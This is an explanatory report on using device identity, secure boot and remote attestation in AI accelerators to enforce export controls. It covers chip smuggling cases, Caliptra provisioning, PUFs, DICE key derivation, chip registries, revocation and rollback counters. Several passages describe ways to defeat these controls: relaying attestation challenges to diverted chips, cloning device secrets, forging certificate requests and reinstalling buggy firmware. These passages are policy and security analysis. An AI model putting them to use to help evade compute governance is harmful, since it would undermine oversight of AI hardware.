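# Device identity, secure boot and remote attestation in AI accelerators as tools of governance

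## Why chips, and what hardware could add to the rules on them

Device identity, secure boot and remote attestation are security functions in processors. Device identity gives each chip a unique secret key. Secure boot allows a chip to start only with software that an approved party has signed. Remote attestation provides a signed statement that a distant party can check to verify which chip is responding and what software it started with. Companies already use these functions to protect data and detect tampering. Some researchers and lawmakers now propose rules on AI, especially export controls, that rely on what the hardware can be used to prove or prevent.

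The chips discussed here are AI accelerators, processors built for the arithmetic of AI models. Nvidia's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) do the same job. An accelerator sits in a server beside an ordinary central processor, the host, which runs the operating system and passes work to the accelerator through a program called a driver. The accelerator also has its own firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls it. A data centre houses thousands of these servers and supplies their power, cooling and network. Whoever owns a server can change any software on its host, so a report that originates there is only about as trustworthy as the owner. This is why there is interest in functions inside the accelerator, where the owner cannot easily tamper with them.

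Chips attract regulators partly because the other ingredients of AI are hard to control. A trained model, for example, is a file that anyone with a copy can duplicate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual case for regulating computing power, or "compute", instead: large training runs need power-hungry buildings that outsiders can detect, a state can deny a buyer advanced chips, and the number of operations performed is a measurable, if rough, proxy for what a model can do. Outsiders can also track chip shipments. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at roughly 800,000. Few firms design the leading accelerators, and a handful of allied countries control their supply chain.

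The case for governing AI through chips weakens with time. As chips and algorithms improve, developers need less hardware to reach a given capability. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, concluded in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) that controls aimed at a fixed capability must therefore keep widening to stay effective. Ansari adds that the concentration of chipmaking, which the approach depends on, may not last long enough for the slower hardware projects to mature.

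### What happens after the sale

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Most checks happen at the sale, when the exporter compares the buyer with an official blacklist. CNAS pointed out that a smuggler can set up a shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it. Once the chips have shipped, neither the exporter nor the Commerce Department has a reliable way to know who holds them.

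Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, explained to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that the company sells chips to computer makers, who build them into machines and sell those to data centres or cloud providers. He also conceded that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him attributing the leak to "our customers' customers' customer".

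One prosecution shows how little an inspection may reveal. *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, summarises an indictment alleging that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from a US manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. False paperwork allegedly named the company as the end user, and a logistics firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. Prosecutors give a specific value for only some of the diverted servers, at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

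When the manufacturer audited the stock that August, the defendants allegedly showed its staff non-working replicas. The auditors recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Before a later inspection by the Commerce Department, surveillance cameras recorded a broker, Ting-Wei Sun, and an associate using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto replicas. In autumn 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Much of the account is still allegation, because a second defendant has pleaded not guilty and a third remains at large.

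Nobody knows how many AI chips are smuggled into China, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the total had reached 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, an Nvidia GPU released in 2022. The median estimate would amount to roughly a third of China's AI compute. Epoch used two methods, one based on exports and the other on the Chinese market. For the first, it added up publicly alleged diversions, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, discounted them for false or inflated allegations, and scaled up the result on the assumption that only about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. This gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of grey-market vendors in China by the volume each might handle, which gave a median of 700,000.

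That agreement provides less support for the estimates than it appears to. Nearly nine-tenths of the alleged diversions come from two cases, the server prosecution and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. The Megaspeed figure is inferred from the gap between the roughly 136,000 GPUs the company imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia catalogued at its sites, and Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed. The assumed detection rate is drawn from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The market-side model is based largely on an earlier CNAS estimate, so its closeness to CNAS's figures confirms little.

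Customs records offer a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch claims only that the gap is consistent with smuggling, and trade statistics also disagree for innocent reasons. Still, even the low end of Epoch's main estimate would be a substantial leak.

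Governments can respond by requiring licences for more exports. In November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences unless the buyer had its headquarters in the United States. Such a rule burdens honest buyers as well as smugglers, and it does not track the chips after the sale. Tom's Guide's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling* describes Fleet Intelligence, a technology that Nvidia intends to help detect diversion further down the supply chain.

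### Hashes, keys, signatures and certificates

A sticker is poor evidence of a device's identity because anyone who can read it can copy it. With cryptography, a device can prove that it holds a secret without revealing it. A small example is enough to illustrate the few ideas behind these methods.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, called the hash. For example, a toy hash function could add the numbers in a file and keep the remainder after division by 33. If a firmware file contains the numbers 12, 7 and 19, the sum is 38, so the hash is 5. If someone changes the 7 to an 8, the hash becomes 6. This toy function is weak, since the same three numbers in another order also give 5. For a real hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, so the hash can stand in for the file.

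A key pair consists of a private key, which its owner keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. The owner uses the private key to make a signature on a hash, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. Suppose a chipmaker's public key is the pair (33, 3) and its private key is 7. To sign the hash 5, the chipmaker raises 5 to the power 7 and keeps the remainder after division by 33:

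5⁷ = 78,125, which leaves 14.

The signature is 14. A chip that receives the file and the signature reverses the step with the public key:

14³ = 2,744, which leaves 5.

The chip also hashes the file. If it gets 5, the file is the one the chipmaker signed. The altered file gives 6, so the check fails. A valid signature shows who approved the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is free of faults.

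This is the basic arithmetic of the RSA signature scheme. A secure version also needs a proper hash function, a standard method of padding the hash before signing it, and far larger numbers. With numbers this small, anyone can see that 33 is 3 × 11. An attacker can use those factors to compute (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 and then find the private key, 7. It is the number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 20. Real RSA keys use products of more than 600 digits, which nobody can factor in practice. Other signature schemes use different arithmetic, but the two keys have the same roles.

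The checker still needs to know whose key it is. A certificate is a signed document that ties a public key to a name. A manufacturer might certify that a certain public key belongs to chip number 1042 by signing that statement with its own private key. A distant party who trusts the manufacturer's public key can check the certificate, then send the chip a new random number and ask the chip to sign and return it. Only a device that holds the chip's private key can produce that signature, and because the number is new, a recording of an old answer won't pass the check.

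### The proposal of 2024

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed using these methods for regulation. Its main proposal was a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would check that the chip's firmware and software were valid and up to date and, where a rule required it, that the chip held a current operating licence, a signed, time-limited permission from the manufacturer or a regulator. If a check failed, the module would stop the chip from running. Approved firmware could then enforce limits on use and support attestation to outsiders. Owners would also have to install security patches, because a chip with outdated firmware would not run.

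CNAS argued that much of this already existed. Apple's iPhones refuse unauthorised applications, and Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. But designers of commercial security features seldom plan for a well-funded attacker with physical possession of the chip, such as a smuggler's customer. CNAS therefore proposed introducing the controls in stages. Firmware updates could deliver early operating licences to exported chips. Tamper-evident hardware, which shows traces of interference, would follow in places inspectors can visit, and stronger protection would later reduce the need for visits. CNAS estimated that the engineering would take 18 months to four years. Even then, states would need a record of who owns each chip, and some inspections.

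CNAS suggested that the Commerce Department promise chipmakers market access, through lighter or more selective export controls on products with the required features, so that they would pay for the research themselves. This was a policy argument with only a sketch of the architecture, and nobody had tested the whole design against determined opponents. Ansari complains that writers on governance often invoke attestation or on-chip metering without asking whether anyone can build them to the necessary standard. His review of 20 mechanisms found that some were ready for use, but the ones that treaties would need most were the least mature.

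The proposal depends on three functions that support one another. Device identity establishes which chip is answering; without it, a report could come from any machine. Secure boot keeps unapproved firmware off the chip, since altered firmware could misstate what the chip is doing. Attestation sends evidence of both the chip's identity and its firmware to a verifier, the party that checks them. Without attestation, a regulator would have to send someone to the building.

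At the warehouse, an inspector with a list of certified keys could have asked each server to sign a fresh random number, and a replica with no working chip inside would have failed at once. But a smuggler could relay the number over the internet to the real chip in China and pass back a valid signature. The signature shows that the chip exists and that someone can reach it, but not that it is in the room, so proposals add a location check based on how quickly the answer returns. Neither check would reveal who rents the chip. Chinese customers may generally use chips in foreign data centres under current US rules, and Epoch excludes that use from its smuggling estimate.

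### Reporting and restricting

Researchers call functions of this kind hardware-enabled mechanisms. Some report on a chip's use, and others limit it. Location checks and attestation only report, so the chip keeps running and people decide how to respond, perhaps by opening an investigation or refusing the next sale. An operating licence limits use because the chip loses function when the licence runs out. A cap on fast communication between chips also limits use, and CNAS describes it as a way to stop a buyer from joining exported chips into a cluster large enough to train a frontier model. The difference matters most when a mechanism fails, because a faulty restriction can halt a data centre, whereas after a faulty report the owner only has to explain what happened. But reporting achieves little if the owner can disconnect the chip from the network and nobody is obliged to follow up when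 the reports stop.

People confuse several simpler tools with these mechanisms. A tracker or tag placed in a shipment follows the packaging. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that approved logistics firms carry chips tagged at the point of sale, with digital waybills to make forgery harder. That could help until the chips reach the first buyer, but it would provide no evidence about a server that leaves the warehouse a year later. A serial number printed on a case is even weaker. In written testimony to a House committee, Gregory Allen cited a December 2024 press investigation that found that smugglers, warned of an inspection, had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines.

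The comparison with a remote off-switch is harder to dismiss, because it partly applies to operating licences. An off-switch is a command that disables a chip from afar, and reporting mechanisms include no such command. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that neither the Chip Security Act, a US bill that calls for location checks on exported chips, nor timing-based checks require a kill switch or a back door. Operating licences don't involve a shutdown command either, but if the authority declines to renew a licence, the chip stops working when the licence expires. A foreign buyer who objects to an off-switch therefore has good reason to object to a licence too, but much less reason to object to attestation alone.

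## Giving each chip a cryptographic identity

A device identity consists of a private key that exists in only one chip and a manufacturer's certificate that ties the matching public key to that chip. The private key never has to leave the chip, which makes it harder to copy than a serial number. Any program that can read a serial number can repeat it, so a number stored inside the chip is no harder to copy than one on a sticker.

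Serial numbers are still useful as labels. If the certificate lists a serial number beside the public key, anyone who checks the chip's signature can also look up the chip in the manufacturer's records. Cloud customers can use this to confirm that their work is running on the machine the provider promised, according to *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) by the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes hardware security standards.

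Manufacturers usually keep the details of this process private, but Caliptra is a public example, an open design for a small security block that chipmakers can build into data-centre processors, including GPUs. CHIPS Alliance (2025), an open-source hardware project, develops it. AMD, Microsoft and Nvidia contributed to the specification, though contributors do not necessarily use the design in their accelerators. The specification sets four conditions for an ideal identity: only the chip can set it, and only during manufacture; no other kind of device can impersonate the chip; nobody can clone the identity onto a second chip; and nobody can extract the private key.

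### From blank chip to certified key

A new chip has no identity. The factory provides one by writing to the chip's fuses, tiny memory elements that can change from 0 to 1 but not back again. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes the sequence, which automated test equipment can carry out on the production line:

1. The tester unlocks the blank chip, checks that its circuits work and writes password-like tokens that will authorise later steps.
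2. After these tests, the tester can lock the chip to close debug access, for example before the chip travels to another site.
3. The tester moves the chip into a manufacturing state, writes a 512-bit random number from which the chip will obtain its device secret, and locks that area of the fuses against further changes.
4. The chip computes a key pair from the secret and produces a certificate request, a file that contains the public key. The private key stays inside.
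5. The tester forwards the request to a hardware security module, a hardened device that holds the manufacturer's certifying key and can sign with it without releasing it. The module checks the request and signs the certificate.
6. The tester moves the chip into its production state, which closes most debug access.

The chip also records its progress in fuses, so nobody can return it to an earlier state. This matters because engineers find faults through debug access, which lets them read and change what is happening inside a chip, and an attacker could use the same access to steal the secret. In OpenTitan, another open security design, the hardware blocks writes to certain root secrets while the test functions are open, according to its *Device Life Cycle*. Once a Caliptra chip is in production, an engineer can reopen debug access only by signing with an authorised key.

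The chip can compute the same private key from the secret each time it starts, so it doesn't have to store the key. The certificate is public and can sit in ordinary storage. Caliptra chips have two certificates, one for a conventional signature scheme and one for ML-DSA, a scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The conventional signature takes up 96 bytes and the ML-DSA signature 4,627.

### Where the secret comes from

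The strength of the identity depends on who could have seen the secret before the chip left the factory. Caliptra allows two methods of producing the random number. In one, a machine at the factory, such as a hardware security module, generates the number and injects it into the chip. Good equipment can generate unpredictable numbers, but the number exists outside the chip for a time, so the machine's operator, someone with access to the tester, or an eavesdropper on the connection between the machine and the tester could keep a copy. A faulty or compromised tester could also inject the same number into many chips, giving them all the same identity.

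In the other method, a random number generator on the chip produces the secret, and the factory burns it into fuses. Nobody outside needs to see the number. In Caliptra, however, it has to leave the security block to reach the fuses, so a chipmaker that had built in a hidden way to read it could copy it. If a defect makes the generator favour certain values, an attacker may also be able to guess the secret, and routine chip tests could miss the fault.

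With either method, Caliptra treats the number in the fuses as an encrypted form of the secret. The hardware decrypts it at each cold start with a separate key, so a copy of the fuse contents alone would not let someone impersonate the chip. CHIPS Alliance still advises chipmakers to consider whether people involved in provisioning could use that key to recover secrets. An owner with laboratory equipment might also try to read the fuses directly.

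The third possible source is a physical unclonable function, or PUF, which uses small manufacturing variations as a fingerprint. Memory cells built to the same design differ slightly, so each tends to settle at either 0 or 1 when the power comes on. The pattern across thousands of cells is different on every chip. A chip can compute its secret from this pattern at each start, so the fuses hold no complete secret for an attacker to read while the power is off.

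Some cells settle differently from one start to the next, and heat or years of use can change a cell's tendency. This noise is a problem because a single wrong bit produces a different cryptographic key. Chips usually store helper data that lets them correct the errors. Suppose a chip has to reproduce a secret bit, 1, from five cells that read 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 at the factory. The helper data records which cells differ from the secret bit, here the first and the fourth. At a later start, the third cell flips and the cells read 0, 1, 0, 0, 1. The chip inverts the first and fourth readings, which gives 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, and takes the majority, which is still 1.

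Five cells per bit would be far too few. If each cell misreads independently 10% of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.9% of the time, and a 256-bit secret would be entirely correct at only about one start in nine. If ageing raised the misreading rate to 15%, the error rate for each bit would roughly triple. Designers therefore use stronger error correction and leave a margin for ageing. If the errors exceed that margin, the chip loses its identity, and a remote verifier cannot tell a genuine but aged chip from a fake. Fuses can fail too, though a fused bit is normally much more stable than a PUF cell.

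Even when a chip uses a physical unclonable function (PUF), someone else may hold a copy of its secret key. If the chip reads its PUF fingerprint and calculates the helper data internally, nobody outside needs to see the secret. But if the factory exports the raw readings to calculate the helper data elsewhere, whoever handles them could reconstruct the secret. Some products use the fingerprint only to encrypt a key supplied by the factory, which may have a copy of that key.

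### A key that depends on the firmware

A key computed from the device secret alone identifies the chip but not its firmware. The Trusted Computing Group's Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) scheme makes keys depend on both. The engine is a small piece of trusted hardware or code that runs as soon as the chip resets. It hashes the first stage of firmware, combines the hash with the device secret, and passes the result to the firmware, which can use it to generate keys.

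The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) gives two ways to combine them:

derived value = H(device secret ‖ H(firmware))

derived value = HMAC(device secret, H(firmware))

Here H is a hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. HMAC is a keyed hash that nobody can compute without the key, in this case the device secret. The specification leaves the choice to the manufacturer but notes that HMAC protects the secret better. Google's *Open Profile for DICE* fills in details that the standard leaves open, such as the exact inputs to the calculation.

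The toy hash from earlier is enough to show the effect. Suppose a chip's device secret is 9 and version 1 of its firmware contains the numbers 12, 7 and 19, which hash to 5. Joining the secret and the hash gives 95. For the outer hash, let the chip square this number and keep the remainder after division by 101:

Version 1: 95² = 9,025, which leaves 36.

Version 2 changes the 7 to an 8, so its hash is 6:

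Version 2: 96² = 9,216, which leaves 25.

The same chip therefore derives 36 under version 1 and 25 under version 2, which lead to different keys. A second chip with the secret 4 would derive 5 under version 1, since 45² = 2,025 leaves a remainder of 5. An attacker could break this toy example by trying every possible secret, but this is infeasible with a 512-bit secret and a real hash function.

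Now suppose that version 2 is malware. It receives 25, but to sign as version 1 it needs 36, which it can't compute without the device secret. The engine has already blocked access to the secret until the next reset. While debug access is open, an attempt to read the secret must likewise fail or return an unrelated value, such as all zeros. DICE keeps the old key from the malware but does not stop the malware from running. Keeping unapproved firmware off the chip is the job of secure boot.

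A legitimate security patch also changes the key, so a manufacturer that certified this key directly would have to issue a new certificate after every update. Caliptra avoids this with a chain of keys. The manufacturer certifies the first key, which depends only on the device secret and so stays the same for the life of the chip. The first key certifies a second, which the owner can renew, and the second certifies a third. The third key depends on the firmware and on whether debug access is open, and its certificate records the firmware's hash and the debug state. A verifier can follow the chain from the manufacturer to a particular chip and then to the firmware it started with.

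If firmware leaks the derived value, an attacker can impersonate the chip running that firmware. The usual remedy is a firmware update, which fixes the fault and changes the derived value, but verifiers must then stop accepting the old one. The engine is another weakness, because some designs let the manufacturer update it. The engine does not measure itself, so such an update normally leaves the derived value unchanged. The keys therefore provide no evidence about the manufacturer's update process, and a verifier has to trust it.

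### Certified keys outside genuine chips

A verifier that accepts a certificate assumes that only genuine chips hold certified keys. Whether this is true depends on what happens in the factory and on who can use the manufacturer's certifying key, because the mathematics of signatures cannot guarantee it.

An attacker who controls the connection between the tester and the hardware security module could replace the chip's certificate request with one for a key on a laptop. The request would look valid because the laptop can prove that it holds the matching private key, so the manufacturer would certify a chip that doesn't exist. CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that the first version of Caliptra did not fully prevent this. In version 2.0, the chip adds an HMAC to the request, and the module checks it before signing. This stops an outsider on the network, but the HMAC depends on a key shared by the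 chip and the module, and anyone who obtains that key can forge a request.

Cloned secrets are harder to spot. If an insider puts the same secret into two chips and requests a certificate for only one, the certification records look normal, and both chips can sign with the certified key. A verifier might notice signatures from the same identity in two places, or reports of more work under that identity than one chip could do. The verifier would not detect the clone if the second chip signed nothing until the first was out of use.

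A factory could also make more chips than the designer ordered, or rescue chips that failed a test, and sell them privately. If the factory can get these chips certified, they will have valid certificates but be missing from the sales records. If it can't, they may still work, because Caliptra does not check its own manufacturer certificate when it starts. A valid certificate shows only that a given chip is genuine, so to detect surplus chips, an auditor would have to reconcile the number of certificates with the number of wafers processed, chips rejected and chips sold.

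The risk is greater if the part that holds the identity is separate from the processor. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a study of hardware for enforcing AI agreements, Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out that someone could divert processors before the factory adds a separate governance component. Building the component into the processor's silicon makes this harder, because every chip then comes with it. But integration takes years and doesn't help with existing chips.

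Theft of the certifying key would do the most damage, because the thief could certify any number of keys for software that imitates a chip, and each certificate would pass the mathematical check. Manufacturers limit the harm by keeping a root key offline and using it to certify lesser keys for individual factories or production periods. If a lesser key leaks, the manufacturer can withdraw it and leave the others in force. Every genuine chip certified under the withdrawn key then needs a replacement certificate or a place on a list of known chips.

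### Hardware security modules, audits and logs

A hardware security module makes the certifying key hard to copy, but it will sign whatever an authorised operator submits. A dishonest employee with that authorisation can therefore misuse the key without stealing it. Manufacturers can require several people to approve each use and compare the module's count of signatures with production records.

Apple has published an unusually full account of such a process for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too large for its phones and computers. At the factory, Apple inventories each server's components and takes high-resolution images of them, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data centre, several teams compare data from independent sources while an outside observer watches, according to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*. Apple certifies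 the server's keys only after this check, and a user's device will not send data to a server without a valid certificate.

Delaying certification this way means a server diverted during shipment has no certificate to misuse. Apple (2026) describes the signing procedure in a report that includes an independent audit by Ernst & Young. People from three Apple teams must take part, and each server must pass five checks. The software they use also checks that the offline hardware security modules have issued no certificates outside the official procedure. The auditor concluded with "reasonable assurance" that Apple's controls were effective from May 2025 to April 2026.

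This is good evidence that a company can run a demanding provisioning process for a year, with thousands of servers in a single signing session, but weaker evidence for the public regulation of chips. The auditor did not examine physical security at the three outside companies that host some of the servers. The audit report is meant for Apple, members of its security research programme and its business customers, and its notice bars other readers from relying on it, so a regulator would need its own audit. Apple also designs the chips, owns the servers and runs the service, whereas an accelerator maker that sells through server manufacturers would have to track hundreds of thousands of chips per quarter across several companies.

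A public log could expose certificates that a manufacturer issued improperly. In an append-only log, each new entry depends on the hashes of earlier ones, so anyone who kept an old copy can detect a deletion or a change. Apple uses such a log for the software on its servers, and users' devices refuse to send data to a server whose software is not in it. A chipmaker could log device certificates too, and verifiers could refuse any certificate not in the log. A thief with the certifying key would then have to publish each false certificate in the log, and an auditor might find it by comparing the log with production records.

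The log would help only if someone checked it. The Trusted Computing Group makes the same point about software logs, which prevent an operator from hiding a malicious version but don't guarantee that anyone has inspected the entries. A log of chips would also reveal how many a manufacturer makes, which it may regard as a trade secret. The manufacturer could give the log only to auditors, but then fewer people would check it.

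All these measures assume that at least one participant is honest. The group notes that customers have less reason to fear collusion if the chipmaker and the cloud operator are separate companies. That separation is disappearing as cloud companies design their own processors. Google, for instance, designs its TPUs and runs them in its own data centres. If the company subject to a rule also certified the chips, a regulator without access to the factory or the logs would have little independent evidence. This is one reason it matters who runs the certifying authority.

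### What a chip registry would record

A certificate identifies a chip but not its owner. To track ownership, a government needs a registry that records who holds each chip and what has happened to it. Ansari notes that one proposal for an international "pause button" on AI development includes chip registries alongside limits on computation and offline licences. The device's public key would make a better index than its serial number, because an inspector can test whether a chip holds the matching private key.

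| Event | What the registry would record | What the chip could confirm by signing |
|---|---|---|
| First sale | Public key, serial number, model, buyer and declared site | The chip exists and the buyer can reach it |
| Resale | Both parties, the date and the new site | The new owner can reach the chip |
| Repair | The chip that the repairer removed and the one that replaced it | The replacement works; the faulty chip may be unable to answer |
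| Scrapping | The date, the method of destruction and a witness | Nothing, once the chip has erased its secrets |

The manufacturer's identity stays with the chip when it is resold, which a registry needs. Security engineers like permanent identities less, because nobody can replace one that leaks. Caliptra therefore lets an owner add fresh random data to a small set of one-time fuses, which changes the second key in the chain. Someone who copied the device secret before delivery can't compute the new key. The owner records the new key when the chip arrives and trusts only that key afterward.

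This protects the owner only if the chip was genuine when it arrived. An attacker who already has the device secret could use it to vouch for a false second key during registration, so CHIPS Alliance tells owners to rely on other evidence as well. If the previous owner of a second-hand chip has used up all the fuses, the chip still works, but the buyer can't create a fresh key. A registry could accept the owner's key for routine checks as long as it kept the link to the permanent key. Otherwise, owners could make a chip look new by changing its key.

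Repairs complicate the record because a server contains several accelerators, each with its own identity. If a technician replaces one, the server keeps its serial number but one of its chip identities changes. In Caliptra, a chip returned to the manufacturer for fault analysis enters a state that reopens debug access and removes it from normal service. The owner should therefore receive a different chip, and the registry would have to close one entry and open another. A smuggler could exploit this by reporting working chips as faulty, so the registry would need confirmation that the manufacturer had received every chip reported as faulty.

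Scrapping is the hardest event to verify. CHIPS Alliance describes a final state in which the chip erases the secrets in its fuses, and a chip can enter it from any other state without authorisation. This keeps secrets out of discarded chips, but the chip can no longer sign anything to prove its identity. A remote verifier therefore cannot tell a destroyed chip from one that is switched off or hidden in another country. An inspector would have to witness the destruction or examine the remains. The designer would also have to ensure that the processor could not do useful work without its identity; otherwise an owner could erase the secrets, report the chip as scrap and go on using it.

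### Revoking an identity

Sometimes a manufacturer has to withdraw an identity, for instance because a secret has leaked or someone obtained a certificate dishonestly. The manufacturer then has to revoke the certificate rather than wait for it to expire, since a Caliptra device certificate has an expiry date of 31 December 9999.

Manufacturers commonly tell verifiers about revoked certificates in one of two ways. They can publish a signed list, which verifiers download from time to time, or run an online service that gives signed answers to queries about individual certificates. CHIPS Alliance recommends that chipmakers run such a service and put its address in each device certificate. The owner's renewable key has no equivalent service, so owners must either keep their own list of accepted keys or revoke a certificate higher up the chain, and that revocation may affect many chips.

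When a manufacturer revokes a chip's identity, verifiers that check the manufacturer's list stop accepting it, but the chip still computes and its private key still produces valid signatures. If cloud customers refuse to send work to a revoked chip, its owner loses business. A smuggler's customer running private workloads loses nothing unless the chip needs some further permission to operate. Verifiers also need a rule for when they can't reach the revocation service. If they accept the chip anyway, an attacker can get a revoked chip accepted by blocking the connection, but if they reject it, a network fault can shut out honest owners.

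Revocation may be the wrong response when a chip goes missing but its device secret is still safe. The certificate remains good evidence of which chip is answering, so an investigator could use it to identify the chip if it ever contacted a verifier again. A registry could mark the chip as missing and leave its certificate valid. A leaked secret is different because a signature might then come from the chip or from anyone with a copy, and no later registry entry would show which.

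## Secure boot: deciding which firmware a chip will run

Secure boot controls what a chip runs by checking the firmware's signature each time the chip starts. A device key only shows which chip is responding.

The firmware check has to begin with code that nobody can replace, because an attacker who could change that code would remove the check. Chips therefore start from boot code in read-only memory (ROM), which manufacturers build into the silicon. The Open Compute Project, through which data-centre companies share hardware designs, requires this first stage to authenticate the next one.

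The boot code also needs a record of whose signature to accept. Public keys can be too large to store cheaply in fuses. One of the quantum-resistant keys Caliptra can use is 20,736 bits long. The factory instead burns a 384-bit hash of the key information into the fuses, and the key arrives with the firmware file. An attacker can put a different key in the file but can't make its hash match the one in the fuses. Caliptra's hash covers a list of keys, so the manufacturer can switch to another key on the list later.

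CHIPS Alliance sets out twelve steps for Caliptra's check, which come down to five:

1. The boot code hashes the list of the manufacturer's keys and compares the result with the hash in the fuses.
2. It checks that the key in use is on the list and that the manufacturer has not revoked it.
3. It checks the manufacturer's signature on the header of the firmware file. The chip's owner signs the header too, and the boot code checks that signature with the owner's key.
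4. The header contains the hash of a table of contents, and the table contains a hash of each piece of firmware. The boot code computes these hashes itself and compares them.
5. It compares the firmware's security version number with a counter in the fuses.

If any step fails, the chip does not run the firmware and signals that it needs a good copy. A chain of hashes links the header to every piece of firmware, so a signature on the header covers the whole file. Caliptra can start up and generate its keys in less than 200 milliseconds.

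Once Caliptra's own firmware is running, it extends the chain to the rest of the chip by checking a signed list of the other firmware and comparing each piece with the list before letting it run. Several components of an accelerator have their own firmware, and Petrie and Aarne note that different companies make some of them. If one component loads unchecked firmware, an attacker could use it to get into the others.

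Secure boot normally covers the firmware but not the driver on the host or the AI programs that the accelerator runs. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI models from the most capable states, calls for accelerators that handle such models to run only authorised, signed code. It reports that code verification on Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depends on a trusted execution environment in the host's processor, a protected area that the machine's operator is not meant to read or alter. The accelerator therefore can't enforce this policy alone.

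### Recording what ran

Measured boot keeps a record of the firmware instead of blocking it. Before a new stage runs, the stage before it computes the new stage's hash, called a measurement, and adds it to a register inside the chip. Software can't set the register to a value of its choice. It can only extend it:

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

The toy function from the DICE example shows the effect. It joins two numbers, squares the result and keeps the remainder after division by 101. Suppose the register starts at 0 and the chip runs two stages with the hashes 5 and 6:

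5, then 6: 05² leaves 25, and 256² leaves 88.

6, then 5: 06² leaves 36, and 365² leaves 6.

5 alone: 05² leaves 25.

The register ends at 88, 6 or 25, so a verifier that expects 88 would detect stages that ran in the wrong order or a missing stage. Malware that loaded later could hide only by finding a measurement that brought the register back to 88, which is easy with a toy function but infeasible with a real one. The register returns to its starting value only when the chip restarts from cold.

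A verifier can't tell from the final value which stages produced it, so the machine also keeps a log of the measurements. The verifier repeats the calculation from the log and compares the result with the register. Nobody has to protect the log, because a changed, missing or reordered entry would produce a different result.

Caliptra keeps a cumulative register beside the register for the current firmware version, which helps with updates that take effect without a restart. Suppose a chip moves from version A to B to C, and someone later finds that attackers could take over version B. If the chip recorded only its first and current versions, it would look the same as a chip that went straight from A to C. With the cumulative register, the two chips report different values. Even malicious code in version B could not erase the evidence that version B had run.

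However, the record is reliable only if each stage measures the next one correctly. A compromised stage can record a false hash for whatever it loads next, and code that no stage measures does not appear in the record. The compromised stage can't remove its own hash, though, if an uncompromised stage recorded it first.

Measured boot is enough for some rules that rely on reporting, because an owner could run any firmware but could not pass it off as the approved version. If the chip is offline, or nobody checks the reports, measured boot prevents nothing. Secure boot still works in those cases because the check takes place inside the chip.

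### Rules written in firmware

Firmware is an attractive way to impose a rule because the manufacturer can update chips already in use. Petrie and Aarne give the simple example of an operating licence. New hardware would take much longer, and they estimate that accelerators with built-in governance hardware would displace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer starts work.

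A rule in firmware binds the owner only if the owner can't load other firmware. Without secure boot, someone could remove the rule from a copy of the firmware, and any owner could install that copy. Secure boot lets whoever controls the signing keys decide whether the rule stays.

A regulator would therefore need the manufacturer's cooperation, since it couldn't add a rule to a chip whose signing keys it didn't hold. It would also need a way to check the manufacturer's work. Petrie and Aarne warn that auditors may struggle to verify that firmware on a proprietary chip works as intended. Even signed firmware may have a bug that lets the owner switch off the rule.

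### Blocking old versions

The manufacturer can fix such a bug in a new release, but the old release still has a valid signature, so an owner who wants to exploit the bug could reinstall it. Rollback protection prevents this with a counter in the chip's fuses. Each release carries a security version number, and the boot code won't run a release whose number is below the counter. If release 5 has the bug and release 6 fixes it, release 5 won't run again once release 6 is installed and the chip has raised its counter from 5 to 6.

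The counter can use one fuse for each step, so that five burnt fuses mean 5 and six mean 6. Ordinary binary numbers wouldn't work, because going from 5 (101) to 6 (110) changes the last digit from 1 back to 0, and a burnt fuse can't be restored. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification for the boot code provides 128 fuses for this number, so the manufacturer can raise it at most 128 times. At one increase a month, the fuses would last ten years and eight months, and at one a week, less than two and a half years.

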